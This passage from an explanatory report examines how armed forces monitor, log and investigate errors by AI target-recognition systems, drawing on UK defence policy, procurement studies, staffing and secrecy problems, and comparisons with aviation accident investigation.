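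The directive is less specific about the monitoring itself. It requires performance to be monitored "at an appropriate rate", according to CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, which warns that a system that tested well can fail six months into use. *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024) also lists performance monitoring during use among the ways the UK Government keeps AI weapons under human control, along with reports, investigations and software updates afterwards.

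An international proposal, *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems* (Conn, Assaad and Tessier, 2025), suggests a public database that describes each autonomous capability, such as facial recognition, with its uses, programming techniques and known risks. Developers would keep a second database, probably confidential, for each weapon system. This database has 11 categories, including the system's internal and external components, the training users need and the risks at each stage from design to deployment.

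This list would help an investigator find out which parts of a weapon interact and who made the decisions about them. Its categories don't include model versions, mission results or incidents, so it couldn't replace the records described above. Conn and colleagues call it a starting point, and an armed force could add the missing categories.

### How much of this happens in practice

There is much less evidence that armed forces do these things than that the rules require them. In *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, Goussac and Boulanin (2026) used public documents, interviews and a closed workshop to examine how Ukraine, the United States and Britain buy military AI. They concluded that it is still hard to tell how states carry out their commitments on responsible AI when they speed up their purchases.

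Ukraine's online defence market lets military units choose from more than 1,000 products. The products reportedly have to pass a legal and ethical review first, but Goussac and Boulanin found few details about how the review works. In November 2025 Britain launched a trial platform, the AI Model Arena, which compares models with its defence ministry's standards for performance and security. The platform could improve testing before a weapon enters service, but it doesn't supply results from missions.

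UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI* reports that every major part of the British ministry has appointed its senior officer, which is some evidence of progress. The appointments are easy to verify, but the public can't see whether any of these officers has ever taken a recogniser out of service. The ministry's risk-assessment toolkit, Part 2 of the directive, is also closed to the public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page from a research project with the ministry's own laboratory. PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive* summarises a paper that identifies eight areas of difficulty in applying the directive, including managing evidence.

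Staffing is also a problem. In March 2025, American newspapers reported that the Pentagon planned to close the offices that help commanders prevent civilian harm and learn from it. In May, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office that oversees realistic testing of weapons to cut its staff from 94 people to 46. Defence media also reported that senior staff were leaving the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which developed the toolkit. It is unclear how many people these offices had by December 2026, so the toolkit's existence is poor evidence that anyone is following it.

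A House of Lords committee found that the UK Ministry of Defence offered AI specialists about half of what companies paid. The UK Government acknowledged "significant challenges" in recruiting and keeping them, and promised more flexible allowances and exchanges with industry.

### Suppliers, cost and secrecy

A supplier may own the model, the training data and the tools for reading the log. The British government says the ministry should keep ultimate ownership of its data and is writing this into its contracts. That would cover footage from a mission, but an investigator who can't get the model or its training pictures still can't explain a mistake.

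Goussac and Boulanin call the contract a critical opportunity because it settles what the supplier must deliver and prove. A contract for a recogniser could require the supplier to hand over every version, keep the old ones, publish the log format and answer investigators within a fixed time. Kwik suggests that states should require manufacturers to build monitoring into their designs, which would also reduce the burden on poorer countries. If a state buys AI as a service, where the supplier keeps updating the software through a cloud platform, it gives up much of its control unless the contract lets it refuse an update.

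The UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* include the reminder that "Responsible AI is not free" and mention training, skills and technical assurance. Staff probably cost more than data storage. If a force collects 1,000 clips a day, one per flight, and an analyst spends 90 seconds on each, the review takes 25 hours, or just over three eight-hour shifts. If 1% of the flights then need an investigation that takes one person two working days, the force needs 20 investigators to keep up. A force that can't afford that many can investigate a random sample of those flights, as long as it reports the result as an estimate.

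Secrecy makes it harder to share what the investigators find. A report that version 12 mistakes tanker lorries for launchers protects civilians, but a report that a version mistakes launchers for lorries shows an enemy how to disguise a launcher. *Britain's military AI revolution* (Overton, 2026) lists secrecy, reliance on private contractors and weak safeguards among the reasons for concern about human control in Britain. An armed force could limit the technical details to people with clearance and still tell every unit where it must not use a version. It could also publish the number of civilians harmed without describing the pattern that caused the error.

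Logs are valuable to an enemy too. The logs on a captured drone may reveal its launch site, its route and the scores at which it attacks. Engineers can reduce this risk with public-key encryption. The drone carries a key that can only encrypt entries, and the key that decrypts them stays at headquarters. This protects the entries already written but not the model, which the drone's computer must be able to read to run it. Some designers may prefer to erase everything on impact, but that would also erase the evidence if the munition hit a civilian vehicle.

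### The comparison with flight recorders

Civil aviation has solved a similar problem. Large airliners carry recorders that store flight data and cockpit sound in a case built to survive a crash, fire and deep water. Under the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, the only purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent further accidents, and investigators work independently of the airline. Conn and colleagues recommend aviation's practice of examining an aircraft's whole history, because the main failure may have happened long before the crash.

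A short transmission can help investigators but leave out much of what they need, as the loss of Air France Flight 447 shows. The airliner automatically sent 24 maintenance messages in its last minutes before crashing into the Atlantic in June 2009. These soon pointed investigators to inconsistent speed readings, but they learned what the crew had done only after a search team found the flight recorders almost two years later, about 3,900 metres down. A munition's final message could provide similar clues, but there would usually be no recorder to find.

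An armoured recorder would take up much of the weight of a 10-kilogram munition, and it would land where the enemy could collect it. A strike on the wrong lorry is also harder to notice than an airliner crash, because the munition has worked mechanically as designed.

Investigators of a mistaken attack also need evidence from people who have reasons not to help. When an airliner crashes, the country where it crashed normally leads the investigation, and the countries of the airline and the manufacturer take part. The country where a strike lands may be the attacker's enemy. The attacker then has the software and telemetry, while the enemy has the site and wreckage, and neither is likely to share them while the war continues.

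Withdrawing a faulty design also has worse consequences in war. When regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 after two crashes, airlines cancelled flights or used other aircraft, and in the United States the grounding lasted 20 months. An army under attack may have no other weapon that can reach a launcher. Its commander is therefore more likely to accept a restriction on using the weapon in towns than a complete withdrawal, and an investigator who can offer that choice is more likely to get a quick decision.

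An independent investigator is easier to copy than the recorder. Britain's Defence Accident Investigation Branch already examines military accidents from outside the chain of command, although it belongs to the defence ministry. A government could give a similar body the power to investigate suspected misidentifications and to demand every version of the model from the supplier. Its staff would need clearance to see the model. Crews would also need some protection when they report their own mistakes, as pilots have under confidential reporting schemes. Without it, the safety office will hear mainly about attacks that outsiders have already discovered.
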